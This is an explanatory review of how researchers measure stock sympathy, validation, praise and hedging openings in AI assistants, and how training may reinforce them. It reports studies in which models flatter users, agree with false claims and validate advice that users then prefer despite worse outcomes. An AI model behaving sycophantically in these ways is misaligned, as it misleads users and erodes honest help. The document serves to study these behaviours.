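# Formulaic Emotional Preambles in AI Assistants: How They Are Measured and How They Affect User Trust

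## What formulaic preambles are and how assistants learn to write

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text one short fragment, or token, at a time. Their answers often start with a sentence or two of reassurance, sympathy, praise or caution. Such an opening is a formulaic preamble when its wording is stock and has little to do with what the user asked. Researchers have counted these openings, tested whether training rewards them and measured how readers react, but the findings do not fully agree. People who rate a single answer often like warm wording, while some regular users call it patronising, a complaint OpenAI addressed when it announced GPT-5.3 Instant.

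Suppose a user writes that their landlord has ignored a dripping tap for three weeks, and asks for a short reminder letter. The assistant begins, "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this. It's completely understandable to feel frustrated, and it's great that you want to stay polite. I'm not a lawyer, but here is a draft you might consider." This preamble contains sympathy, validation, praise and a caveat, in that order, none of which changes the letter that follows.

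In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) distinguish praise from validation by whether the sentence evaluates the user. "I understand why you feel that way" is validation because it accepts a feeling without judging the user, while "That is a brilliant insight" praises the user's thinking.

Validation is wording that reassures users that their feelings or views are normal or justified. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case in which someone asked how to stop overthinking when people do not text back. A human adviser suggested remembering all the times the asker had been unable to reply at once. OpenAI's GPT-4o began by calling the anxiety "completely understandable" and added that the user was not alone.

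A hedge is wording that weakens a claim or expresses uncertainty, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Linguists have studied hedges since George Lakoff's work in 1973 and regard them as a normal part of competent speech, because speakers need to show how committed they are to a statement. Hedges give readers only a rough idea of confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers to mark the lowest and highest confidence that a model's phrasing could imply, and the range for the average English expression was about 23 percentage points wide. A hedge also helps only if it matches how likely the model is to be wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities tracked accuracy better than their expressed confidence did. Some hedges may be performed, as "I'm not a lawyer" seems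 to be before a letter about a tap. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that existing work on detecting hedges does not separate performed hesitancy from real uncertainty.

An empathy template is a recurring sequence of moves. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) call each move a tactic, sort the tactics into ten types and look for recurring sequences. In a typical sequence, the response restates the problem, validates the feeling and then gives advice and information. Two answers can follow this template without sharing a phrase, so a search for stock expressions would miss the similarity.

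*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a critical review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or discourse pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Repetition alone therefore does not make wording formulaic. Technical terms recur because they are necessary to discuss the subject, and reassurance may suit someone who has just disclosed something painful. "I'm so sorry" fits a reply to a message about a parent's death, but not a reply to a request for a spreadsheet formula.

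The review therefore proposes measuring both the share of answers that contain the phrase and the share in which an annotator finds at least one use of it unnecessary or inappropriate. If a phrase appears in 40 out of 100 answers and annotators object to it in 30, the figures are 40% and 30%, and only the second measures formulaic use. The comparison text also has to be the same kind of writing, because a support conversation contains more reassurance than an encyclopedia article, whoever writes it.

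### Stock wording and sycophancy

Sycophancy means flattering or agreeing with users more than the facts or the situation warrant. It often appears alongside stock validation, but the two are different faults. Wu and colleagues observe that one assistant can be sycophantic in a single sentence, while another that repeats stock phrases can still reject a false claim. Detecting sycophancy therefore requires comparing what the answer endorsed with what deserved endorsement, because counting phrases only detects repetition.

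Researchers disagree about whether emotional validation counts as sycophancy. Early sycophancy tests used claims with a known answer and measured whether the model agreed when a user said something false. Cheng and colleagues thought this was too narrow for personal advice, which often has no single correct answer. They borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the positive self-image a person tries to maintain around others, and defined social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face. Their tests include emotional validation and indirect, hedged language among the signs of social sycophancy.

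Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that this kind of scoring can penalise ordinary kindness. They imagine a user who insists that the earth is flat and whose peers have just humiliated them for it. A good answer firmly states that the earth is round and shows some warmth about the humiliation. Their benchmark scores factual firmness and warmth separately because a model can show one without the other. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly does not count politeness, warmth or appropriate empathy as sycophancy unless the model gives up its independent judgement.

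But the objection does not justify stock sympathy. Under the rules in *FIGS*, an answer should acknowledge what the user shared without inventing feelings. The user with the dripping tap never mentioned frustration. A generic sympathetic phrase is also inadequate if later replies ignore what the user disclosed.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that models represent false agreement and praise separately. The researchers used claims such as "18 − 12 = 5". A model that repeats the 5, although it answers 6 under a neutral prompt, shows sycophantic agreement. If it adds "You are brilliant", that counts as praise, whether or not it gets the sum right. The researchers found separate directions in the model's internal activity for sycophantic agreement, agreement with correct claims, and praise. Adding or subtracting one direction strengthened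 or weakened its behaviour and barely changed the others. The main tests used simple arithmetic and facts and did not cover sympathy or validation, but the result gives a reason to doubt that a fix for false agreement would also remove flattering openings.

Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it. In *Sycophantic Praise*, "Great job working through the problem!" suits a five-year-old who has solved a sum, but similar congratulations are too much for an engineer. The researchers estimate how much praise the user's contribution and expected ability warrant, then count only the praise beyond that. This estimate requires judgement. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled answers for excessive praise had an agreement score of 0.58 with each other and an average of 0.45 with the researchers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

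### From example answers to preferred answers

Training starts with a very large body of text, from which the model learns to predict the next token. After this stage, the model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) shows such a model completing a sentence about the US president in 2006. It produces the right name, then continues with unrelated fragments of web text.

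The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers assemble prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The model learns to imitate whatever the examples contain, including their openings. Many of the examples now come from other language models, so one model's stock phrases can pass to later models.

Developers then collect preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a rater chose. Lambert illustrates differences of style with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. The blunt reply begins "You'll be fine" and tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one begins "That sounds really stressful, and it's a normal reaction." It also gives better advice, suggesting one quick practice run and choosing the one or two points that matter most. A rater who picked the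 warm reply might have liked the sympathy, the advice or both, and the pair does not show which.

A reward model turns many such choices into a scoring rule. It is usually a language model with an added output that gives any answer a single number. The standard version follows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answers 1 and 2 have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is

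$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference matters: adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log σ(chosen score − rejected score), averaged over the pairs. A one-point gap in the right direction costs 0.31 and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 1.31.

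Preference training is the last step. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and learn directly from the pairs. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the assistant drifts from the starting model, because the score only approximates what users want.

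A small calculation shows how this could turn a mild preference into a habit. Suppose raters prefer an answer with a sympathetic opening 55% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal. A reward model that fits their choices exactly gives the opening a bonus of about 0.2 points. In theory, the optimal model under a drift penalty of weight λ multiplies the odds of using the opening by $e^{b/\lambda}$, where *b* is the bonus. With λ at 0.05, the multiplier is about 55, which would raise the opening's frequency from 10% of answers to about 86%. Real training runs may not reach that point, but the standard reward model also scores each answer separately, so it doesn't account for a user having already read the same opening forty times.

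Lambert lists "Certainly!", uninformative hedging and over-apologising among the common signs that early chat models had been over-optimised for the reward. But preference training does not explain everything. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each training step and found sycophancy well established by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons. Their tests measured sycophancy, including social validation, but not stock openings themselves.

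Researchers also use language models in place of human raters. A model judge is a language model instructed to label an answer or choose between two. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models, which score each answer, from judges, which pick the better one. It tests both on pairs such as a plain statement about the benefits of exercise and a version that opens "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Judges are cheap and fast, but they may favor certain kinds of answers, so careful studies compare their decisions with human ones. The GPT-4o judge that Cheng and colleagues used matched the majority label of three human annotators more than 83% of the time.

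### What users feel and what they do

Studies of how users respond measure several things that people commonly lump together as a good or bad experience. Liking is how much someone enjoys or prefers an answer. Self-reported trust is how much they say on a questionnaire that they trust the assistant. Reliance is how often they act on its answers, right or wrong, and task success is whether they reach a correct or good result with its help. Perceived condescension is a user's sense that the assistant is talking down to them, managing them or treating them as fragile.

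These measures can give different results for the same exchange. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets a kind, confident and wrong answer. If they like the answer, report trusting it and take the pills, then liking, trust and reliance are all high even though the task has failed. Someone else might find the correct dose beneath a paragraph about how valid their worries are, and get the right result but feel patronised. More reliance is good only when the answers are correct, so a study of reliance needs to include some wrong ones.

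Wu and colleagues cite three experiments with 2,405 participants that Myra Cheng and co-authors published in *Science* in 2026. Validating advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. Participants still rated the validating assistants higher on preference and trust, so the advice would have looked like an improvement if the study had measured only ratings.

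Perceived condescension is the hardest of these to infer from text. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that praising someone more than their ability warrants may seem patronising. They had annotators judge whether praise was excessive, but did not ask recipients how it felt. An answer that annotators find excessive may not bother the person who receives it.

Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the problem. Phrase counts show how often an expression occurs, and labelled passages show what it does and where in the answer it appears. Public votes on chatbot answers record many real choices, but the answers differ in tone, length and correctness all at once. Controlled pairs, in which one answer is a rewrite of the other, can isolate the effect of tone, provided that the rewrite changed nothing else. Training experiments can show at which stage of training a model picks up a habit.

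Randomised experiments are the best source of evidence on how preambles affect people, because they can measure reliance and task success directly. But a session with a few answers gives participants little time to tire of a phrase. Regular users have had that time, and researchers can use their complaints to decide what to test. The complaints can't show how common the irritation is, because nobody knows how many satisfied users stayed silent.

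## Counting stock phrases, hedges and repeated openings

The simplest evidence about formulaic preambles comes from counting phrases. A researcher collects answers, searches their openings for phrases such as "I'm so sorry" or "great question", and reports how often they appear. Anyone with the same text and list can repeat the count, and a computer can run it over millions of words. The hard part is deciding which phrases to count and what to compare the counts with.

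### From an opening to a rate

The researcher first has to isolate the opening, and a simple way is to take the first two sentences. In the reply about the dripping tap, this captures the sympathy, validation and praise but misses "I'm not a lawyer", which starts the third sentence. A longer window would catch the caveat, but it would also include real content from answers that get to the point immediately. Wu and colleagues add that researchers should separate a model's visible reasoning from its final answer, because a phrase that recurs in the reasoning is weak evidence about the answer.

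The next step is to list the expressions to search for. Wu and colleagues sort verbal tics into seven categories that could serve as headings for the list: favourite words such as "delve", stock framing, rhetorical templates, praise and validation, canned empathy, local repetition, and excessive elaboration. A preamble can fall under several of these. "Great question" is praise, "I'm here for you" is canned empathy, and a caveat that adds nothing is excessive elaboration. The review pairs each category with a question that a search can't answer, such as whether the reassurance addresses the details of what the user disclosed.

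Small decisions about which phrases to count can change the result. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put each of 500 medical questions three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They looked for disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", using manual review and regular expressions (search patterns that match several variants of a phrase). The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. They did not count advice to see a doctor, because it is not an explicit statement of the model's own limits. That suits a study of disclaimers, but it means the fall does not show that cautious wording in general disappeared.

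Hedges need more rules, because many are short, common words with other uses. A detailed lexicon comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, who asked four models to judge 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and explain their verdicts. Their hedges include "seems", "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear". They also count boosters, words such as "clearly" and "definitely" that signal confidence. The score is

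$$\text{net stance} = \frac{\text{boosters} - \text{hedges}}{\text{words}} \times 100$$

A 120-word explanation with one booster and four hedges scores −2.5. The search matches whole words, so it does not find "may" inside "maybe". It ignores a marker if "not", "never" or a similar word is among the three words before it. The analysis excludes explanations shorter than 20 words because a single hedge would change their scores too much.

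The researchers also removed "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" from the list of hedges. They read 200 randomly chosen uses of these words and found no true hedges. About two thirds were assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest were phrases like "It's reasonable to feel upset". Because these words express validation, keeping them on the list would have meant counting reassurance as uncertainty.

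Another approach starts from the hedges that models produce. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), researchers extracted these hedges and prompted a language model to merge the variants. Without merging, a frequent hedge can be counted as several rarer ones. "Possible" and "possibly" become one entry, while "not certain" and "uncertain" stay separate.

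The next step is to convert the hits to a rate. The share of answers containing a phrase suits openings, since each answer has only one. Hedges can occur anywhere, and a long answer has more room for them, so a rate per 100 words is usually fairer. The two measures can differ sharply. One "I'm so sorry" amounts to 2 per 100 words in a 50-word answer and 0.2 in a 500-word answer, although the user reads the same apology.

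### A worked example with invented counts

Suppose a search finds a sympathy opener in 180 of 1,000 answers from an assistant, and in 20 of 1,000 answers that people wrote to the same prompts. In this invented example, the assistant opens with sympathy nine times as often as people do.

The total of 180 sympathetic openings in 1,000 answers combines two very different rates. When the user was distressed, the assistant opened with sympathy in 120 of 200 answers (60%). When the request was neutral, such as converting a recipe to metric units, it did so in 60 of 800 (7.5%). The second rate is the informative one, because neutral requests don't call for sympathy. The total also depends on the mix of prompts. With 500 prompts of each kind, the same rates would produce about 338 sympathetic openings instead of 180.

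The search makes mistakes too. Its precision is the share of hits that really are sympathy openers, and its recall is the share of real openers that it finds. A researcher can estimate both by reading a random sample of answers, including some that the search did not flag. If precision is 0.9, then 162 of the 180 hits are real. If recall is 0.75, those 162 are only three quarters of all the openers, so the corrected total is

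$$\frac{180 \times 0.9}{0.75} = 216$$

Applying the same correction to each group of prompts separately would give wrong results. Precision falls where openers are rare, because false alarms make up a larger share of the hits. The search wrongly flagged 18 of the 784 answers without an opener, a false-alarm rate of about 2.3%. The last column of the table assumes that this rate and the recall are the same for both kinds of prompt.

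| Prompts (invented data) | Answers | Hits | Raw rate | Estimated real openers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distressed | 200 | 120 | 60% | 159 (79%) |
| Neutral | 800 | 60 | 7.5% | 57 (7%) |
| All | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 216 (22%) |

The simple formula would have put the neutral figure at 72. The human baseline is less reliable. The search flagged only 20 of 1,000 human answers, but with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, it would flag about 23 even if none contained a sympathy opener. People may have used almost no sympathy openers, in which case the true ratio is far above nine. Someone would have to read those 20 answers to find out.

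Real data can be just as uneven. The only 2022 model that Sharma and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave disclaimers in 80.7% of answers about mental health and 0.3% of answers about medication safety, so its average of 26.3% is far from both rates. OpenAI's models alone show the same decline as the averages across companies, with 16.5% for GPT-4 and none for GPT-4.5, so the mix of companies in the later averages could explain only part of it.

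The way a user tells a story can affect the count. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the same conflicts in the third person, the models' explanations became more confident by 0.082 on the net stance score. The difference is less than one marker per 1,000 words, but it is a reason to give people and models exactly the same prompts.

### Finding phrases without a list

A list of stock phrases misses any that its compilers didn't think of, so researchers can instead compare a large body of model text with human text to find overused phrases. *Antislop* (2025) used 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model and divided the frequency of each word, word pair and three-word sequence by its frequency in human writing. In the output of Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as frequent as in human text, and the sequence "heart hammered ribs" about 1,200 times. The most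 over-represented items form a model's "slop fingerprint", and models from the same family tend to have similar fingerprints.

Such ratios tend to be highest for phrases that people rarely use. A phrase that appeared in 3 of 1,000 model answers and 1 of 100,000 human ones would have a ratio of 300. If "I understand" appeared in 400 of 1,000 model answers and 200 of 1,000 human ones, its ratio would be only 2, yet a regular user would see it often. For preambles, the difference between the two rates matters at least as much as the ratio.

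*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model had produced an answer, then examined the phrases it relied on most. ChatGPT tended to open with "certainly" or "below is", while Claude more often referred back to the prompt with phrases such as "based on the text". This method finds phrases that distinguish one model from another, so it would miss a sympathetic opening that every assistant overused equally.

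Overall repetition can be measured without choosing phrases to count. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares about eight million words of model-generated literary text with the same amount of human writing, and divides the number of different four-word sequences by the total number of four-word sequences. The ratio is 0.69 for the models and 0.89 for people, and a lower ratio means more repetition. The two collections need to be the same size because the ratio falls as a collection grows. One generated book used "despite these challenges" 16 times and "I began to" more than 50 times.

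Two sentences can also share a pattern without sharing many words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and searched for recurring sequences, which they call syntactic templates. "I'm sorry you're dealing with this" and "I'm glad you're asking about that" both become pronoun, verb, adjective, pronoun, verb, verb, preposition, determiner. The researchers looked for sequences of four to eight parts of speech and kept the 100 most common in each collection. They reported the share of texts with at least one template and the number of templates relative to text length.

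When models summarised film reviews, 95% of their texts contained a template of six tags, compared with 38% of the human texts. In systematic reviews of medical evidence, the figures were 88% for models and 83% for people, because human authors follow a set format there too. Without the human texts for comparison, the models would look highly formulaic in both genres, even though they were much more formulaic than people only in the film summaries.

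Shaib and colleagues also traced the templates of OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. About 75% of them occurred in a sample of text from the first stage of training, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. The model had learned them by its earliest saved version, well before fine-tuning. So some repetitive grammar seems to come from ordinary text rather than raters' preferences, although the study did not look at sympathetic openings. The method also cannot distinguish sympathetic openings from others with the same grammar. The two sentences above have identical tags, although one offers sympathy and the other approves of a question.

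Similarity scores compare whole answers rather than particular phrases or grammar. A program called an embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists. A score near 1 means that two answers are nearly alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Some shared exact wording, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used when asked to describe a range of phone cases. But because the score mainly reflects meaning, it can also be high when two models give the same advice in quite different words.

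A high similarity score also needs a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, whose similarity is naturally very low. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original study described as convergence. The original pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much of the score reflects that the answers address the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

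*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), a later study, compared 23 models with people in 13 languages. The models' answers were more alike than human ones in every language, with the largest gap in Japanese. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. These results make the general claim that models give similar answers more credible, but they do not show how much of the similarity lies in stock wording.

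### Do the counts match what readers notice?

"Slop" is a popular name for generic, low-quality AI text. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19 people with backgrounds in writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields to define the term. Professional copy-editors then marked problems in news articles and short answers to search queries. Three of the editors mostly agreed on where the problems were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with the other's. But they agreed barely more than chance would predict on whether a whole text was slop.

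Automatic measures predicted these verdicts poorly. The best one used only grammatical features. Given one text that an editor had called slop and one that the same editor had not, it would rank the pair correctly 64% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measures based on vocabulary did worse. When prompted with the editors' guide, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labeled 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labeled about a third. Irrelevant material was the strongest predictor of the editors' verdicts across the whole collection, and counting words cannot detect it. The study did not cover support conversations, but irrelevance is a large part of the problem with preambles too.

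An older study, *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024), related words directly to empathy ratings. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral answered 120 Reddit posts about everyday troubles, and 202 people rated how empathic the answers seemed. The researchers tried to predict the ratings from the 200 most common words and word pairs and the 20 most common emojis. Emojis received the largest positive weights, although only the broken heart was statistically significant. "Sorry" and "really sorry" came next, and "valid" also had a positive weight. The same vocabulary could also be used to identify which model had written an answer, with "completely understandable" indicating GPT-4 and "sorry to hear" indicating Mistral.

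These weights do not show that an apology raises a rating. Only Llama 2 used emojis, so the emoji weights may partly reflect other features of its answers. Mistral's answers stood out for their apologies but received the lowest average rating, 3.74 out of 5, compared with 4.04 for GPT-4 and 4.02 for Llama 2. The predictions were off by 0.44 points on average, and because the average ratings were so close to 4, guessing 4 every time might have done almost as well. The study is an early sign that raters might reward stock sympathy, but the models it tested are now several generations old.

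### Other languages

Most phrase lists are in English and do not translate well. Wu and colleagues point out that searching Chinese text requires explicit rules for where words begin and end, and that conversations about programming often mix Chinese and English. They recommend matching prompts by purpose instead of translating them word for word, and using raters who know both the language and the task.

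Normal hedging also varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), researchers prompted models to express their confidence and sorted the expressions by strength. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions weakened the claim. In Mandarin, 80% strengthened it, compared with 53% in German and 42% in English. These differences broadly match the habits linguists have documented in speakers of each language. A hedging rate that looks excessive by English standards may therefore be ordinary in Japanese, so each language needs its own human baseline.

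### What a count leaves out

Any fixed list of phrases will miss paraphrases. "That must be exhausting" offers the same sympathy as "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this" but shares no words with it. Phrase counts miss the empathy template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found for the same reason. Hedges are also hard to count because common words have several uses. "You could call the landlord" makes a suggestion, while "the landlord could be away" expresses doubt, and the lexicon of van Nuenen and Sachdeva counts both as hedges. It only partly captures longer hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but".

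Even a correct count of hedges cannot show whether they were warranted. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the visible reasoning of three models and found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B hedged most, at 3.91 hedges per 100 words. But a model judge found serious checking of the verdict in only 14% of QwQ-32B's reasoning, the lowest share of the three, compared with 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Wu and colleagues add a third measurement, belief distortion, to recurrence (the share of answers that contain a phrase) and appropriateness (the share in which annotators object to it). Belief distortion concerns what the assistant endorses. To measure it on a factual question, the researcher records the first answer, the user's challenge, any new evidence and the revised answer, then counts changes towards the truth separately from changes away from it. If a developer bans "great question", recurrence will fall,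 but the assistant may still give up correct answers under pressure.

The review also recommends finding candidate phrases in one sample and counting them in another, because a phrase that ranked first partly by luck will usually look less common the second time. Messages from one long conversation are not independent, so researchers should treat the conversation as the unit when they calculate uncertainty.

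Each count also needs an exact date, because a service can change while its name stays the same. The Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version modified to repeat itself less. Xiaomi's own repetition figures are for identical calls to software tools, not phrases in conversation.

There are few comparable measurements of the newest models. Wu and colleagues checked the current models of eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and found mostly user reports and companies' own descriptions. One of the few figures comes from Anthropic, whose automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. The score covers excessive praise, agreement and contrition, and can't be used to work out how many ordinary answers begin with a stock phrase.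 EQ-Bench, a set of public writing tests, publishes a Slop Score with explicit weights for overused words, contrast constructions and three-word sequences. It applies to creative writing and essays, so researchers would have to validate it separately for conversation.

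## Labelling what each passage does

To measure what a passage does, researchers have to read it and label its purpose. They can also record the order of the labels to see how often reassurance comes before advice. But labelling is slower than counting words and depends on the reader's judgement, so the results are less reliable when readers disagree. For large collections, researchers now often use another language model to do the labelling, and its labels may differ from those people would give.

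### Ten tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues started with a list of behaviours described in research on empathy, social support and active listening. Three raters revised the list as they labelled responses, and ended with ten tactics. The researchers later used the letters in the table to write each response as a string.

| Tactic | What the writer does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional expression (X) | States their own reaction | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
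| Validation (V) | Reassures the user or treats a feeling as normal | "You're not overreacting" |
| Paraphrasing (P) | Restates the user's situation or feelings | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Empowerment (E) | Praises the user's character or abilities | "You are going to get through this" |
| Reappraisal (R) | Offers another way to see the situation | "that was out of your control" |
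| Advice (A) | Suggests something to do | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Information (I) | Gives facts or resources | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| Questioning | Asks about the user's situation or feelings | "How are you feeling?" |
| Assistance | Offers personal help | "I'm here for you if you want to talk" |

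The raters labelled phrases, so one sentence could contain several tactics. Under their coding guide, "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed" is validation up to "that" and paraphrasing after it. In the preamble to the letter about the dripping tap, "I'm so sorry" would be emotional expression, "It's completely understandable to" validation and "it's great that" empowerment. The phrases that follow them, "you're dealing with this", "feel frustrated" and "you want to stay polite", would all be paraphrasing.

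The guide's definition of paraphrasing includes feelings that the writer infers, as in "You must be terrified", so it would cover "feel frustrated" even though the user said nothing of the kind. A label therefore records the purpose of a phrase, not whether it is true of the user.

To check their agreement, the three raters all labelled the same 100 responses, half written by people and half by GPT-4 Turbo. Their agreement on individual sentences was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Turning one rater's sequence of labels for a response into another's took an average of 3.68 insertions, deletions or substitutions, and the sequences averaged 10.6 labels. Raters who mostly agreed about individual sentences could therefore still produce noticeably different sequences. One rater then labelled the remaining responses alone.

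### Who wrote the responses

Study 1 used 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, on subjects such as relationships, work and mental health. The researchers used Upwork, a freelancing site, to hire writers with psychology degrees or similar training, and kept 290 responses from 27 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered all 101 posts, for a total of 303 AI responses.

Study 2 was larger, with 1,000 posts. The human response to each was the most upvoted Reddit comment of at least 100 words. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 produced a total of 2,962 responses (Microsoft's content filter blocked GPT-4o from answering 38 posts). Together, the two studies compared 3,265 AI responses with 1,290 human ones.

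In Study 1, paraphrasing, or restating something about the user, appeared in every response from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 and in 97% of Qwen2.5's. Validation appeared in 90% to 96% of responses, depending on the model, and advice in 89% to 99%. The hired writers came close to these rates for paraphrasing (91%) and advice (89%).

The larger differences were in what the models left out. Llama 3.1 asked a question in 10.9% of its responses, GPT-4 Turbo in 5.9% and Qwen2.5 in 0.9%. No model claimed a similar experience, while 17% of the human responses did. GPT-4 Turbo never offered personal help. The lack of questions may matter most to someone seeking support, because the models reassured people without asking much about their situations.

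In Study 2, AI responses again nearly always included paraphrasing (95% to 99.8%), and 89% to 96% included validation. Advice fell to 55% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and to 81% for Qwen3. The Reddit commenters wrote very differently from the hired writers. They told a story about themselves in 68% of comments and gave less validation, paraphrasing and advice.

In Study 1, both models and people used between 5.1 and 5.5 different tactics per response on average, so the models' responses were no simpler than the human ones. The models' responses resembled each other because the models kept using the same tactics and, as the next step of the analysis found, putting them in much the same order.

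### From responses to letter strings

The researchers replaced each tactic with its letter and merged consecutive repeats, so four suggestions in a row became a single A. For example, this invented response would become XPVPAIVA: "I'm so sorry you lost your job. It makes sense that you're scared. Call the benefits office today, because payments can take weeks. That's a hard call to make, so ask a friend to sit with you." The sympathy is X, "you lost your job" is P, "It makes sense" is V and "you're scared" is P. The rest is advice (A), information (I), validation (V, "That's a hard call to make") and more advice (A).

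They looked for common sequences with regular expressions, the search patterns that Sharma and colleagues used to find medical disclaimers. Here the patterns match tactics instead of words. Pattern 1, the shortest, is

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The `^` means the match must begin at the start of the response. Square brackets contain the letters allowed at that point, `?` makes an item optional, and `+` means one or more. So a matching response may begin with an emotional expression, and must then have at least one paraphrase or validation. Next, it may have one emotional expression or piece of empowerment, and must then have at least one piece of advice, information or paraphrasing.

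In XPVPAIVA, `X?` matches the X and `[PV]+` matches PVP. `[XE]?` is optional and matches nothing here, and `[AIP]+` matches AI. The next letter is V, which `[AIP]+` cannot match, so Pattern 1's match ends after six of the eight letters.

Pattern 3 adds two more groups:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

The new `[VXER]+` matches the V and the last `[AIP]+` matches the final A, so Pattern 3 matches all eight letters. Pattern 5 adds the same two groups again, so it would fail on this string, which has no letters left. The researchers wanted longer patterns to include such short responses, so they counted a response under Pattern 5 if any shorter pattern matched it to the end.

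Two percentages describe how well a pattern fits. Coverage across responses is the percentage of responses that the pattern matches at all. Coverage within responses is the average percentage of letters that the pattern accounts for in the responses it matches. In our example, Pattern 1 accounts for 75% of the letters and Pattern 3 accounts for 100%.

The paper's summary reports that the template "covers 81–92% of the response". According to the Methods, this is a percentage of letters, not words, and one letter can stand for two words or a hundred. A response with a 20-word opening of sympathy, paraphrase and validation, followed by 150 words of uninterrupted advice, would be labelled XPVA. The opening would make up three quarters of the letters but only 12% of the words. The measure is good for comparing structure, but it doesn't show how much a user has to read before reaching something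 useful.

| Writer | Average words | Responses matching Pattern 1 | Responses matching Pattern 5 | Letters covered by Pattern 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Study 1** | | | | |
| Hired writers | 234 | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| **Study 2** | | | | |
| Reddit commenters | 183 | 12% | 6% | 90% |
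| GPT-4o | 179 | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 168 | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 120 | 62% | 60% | 81% |

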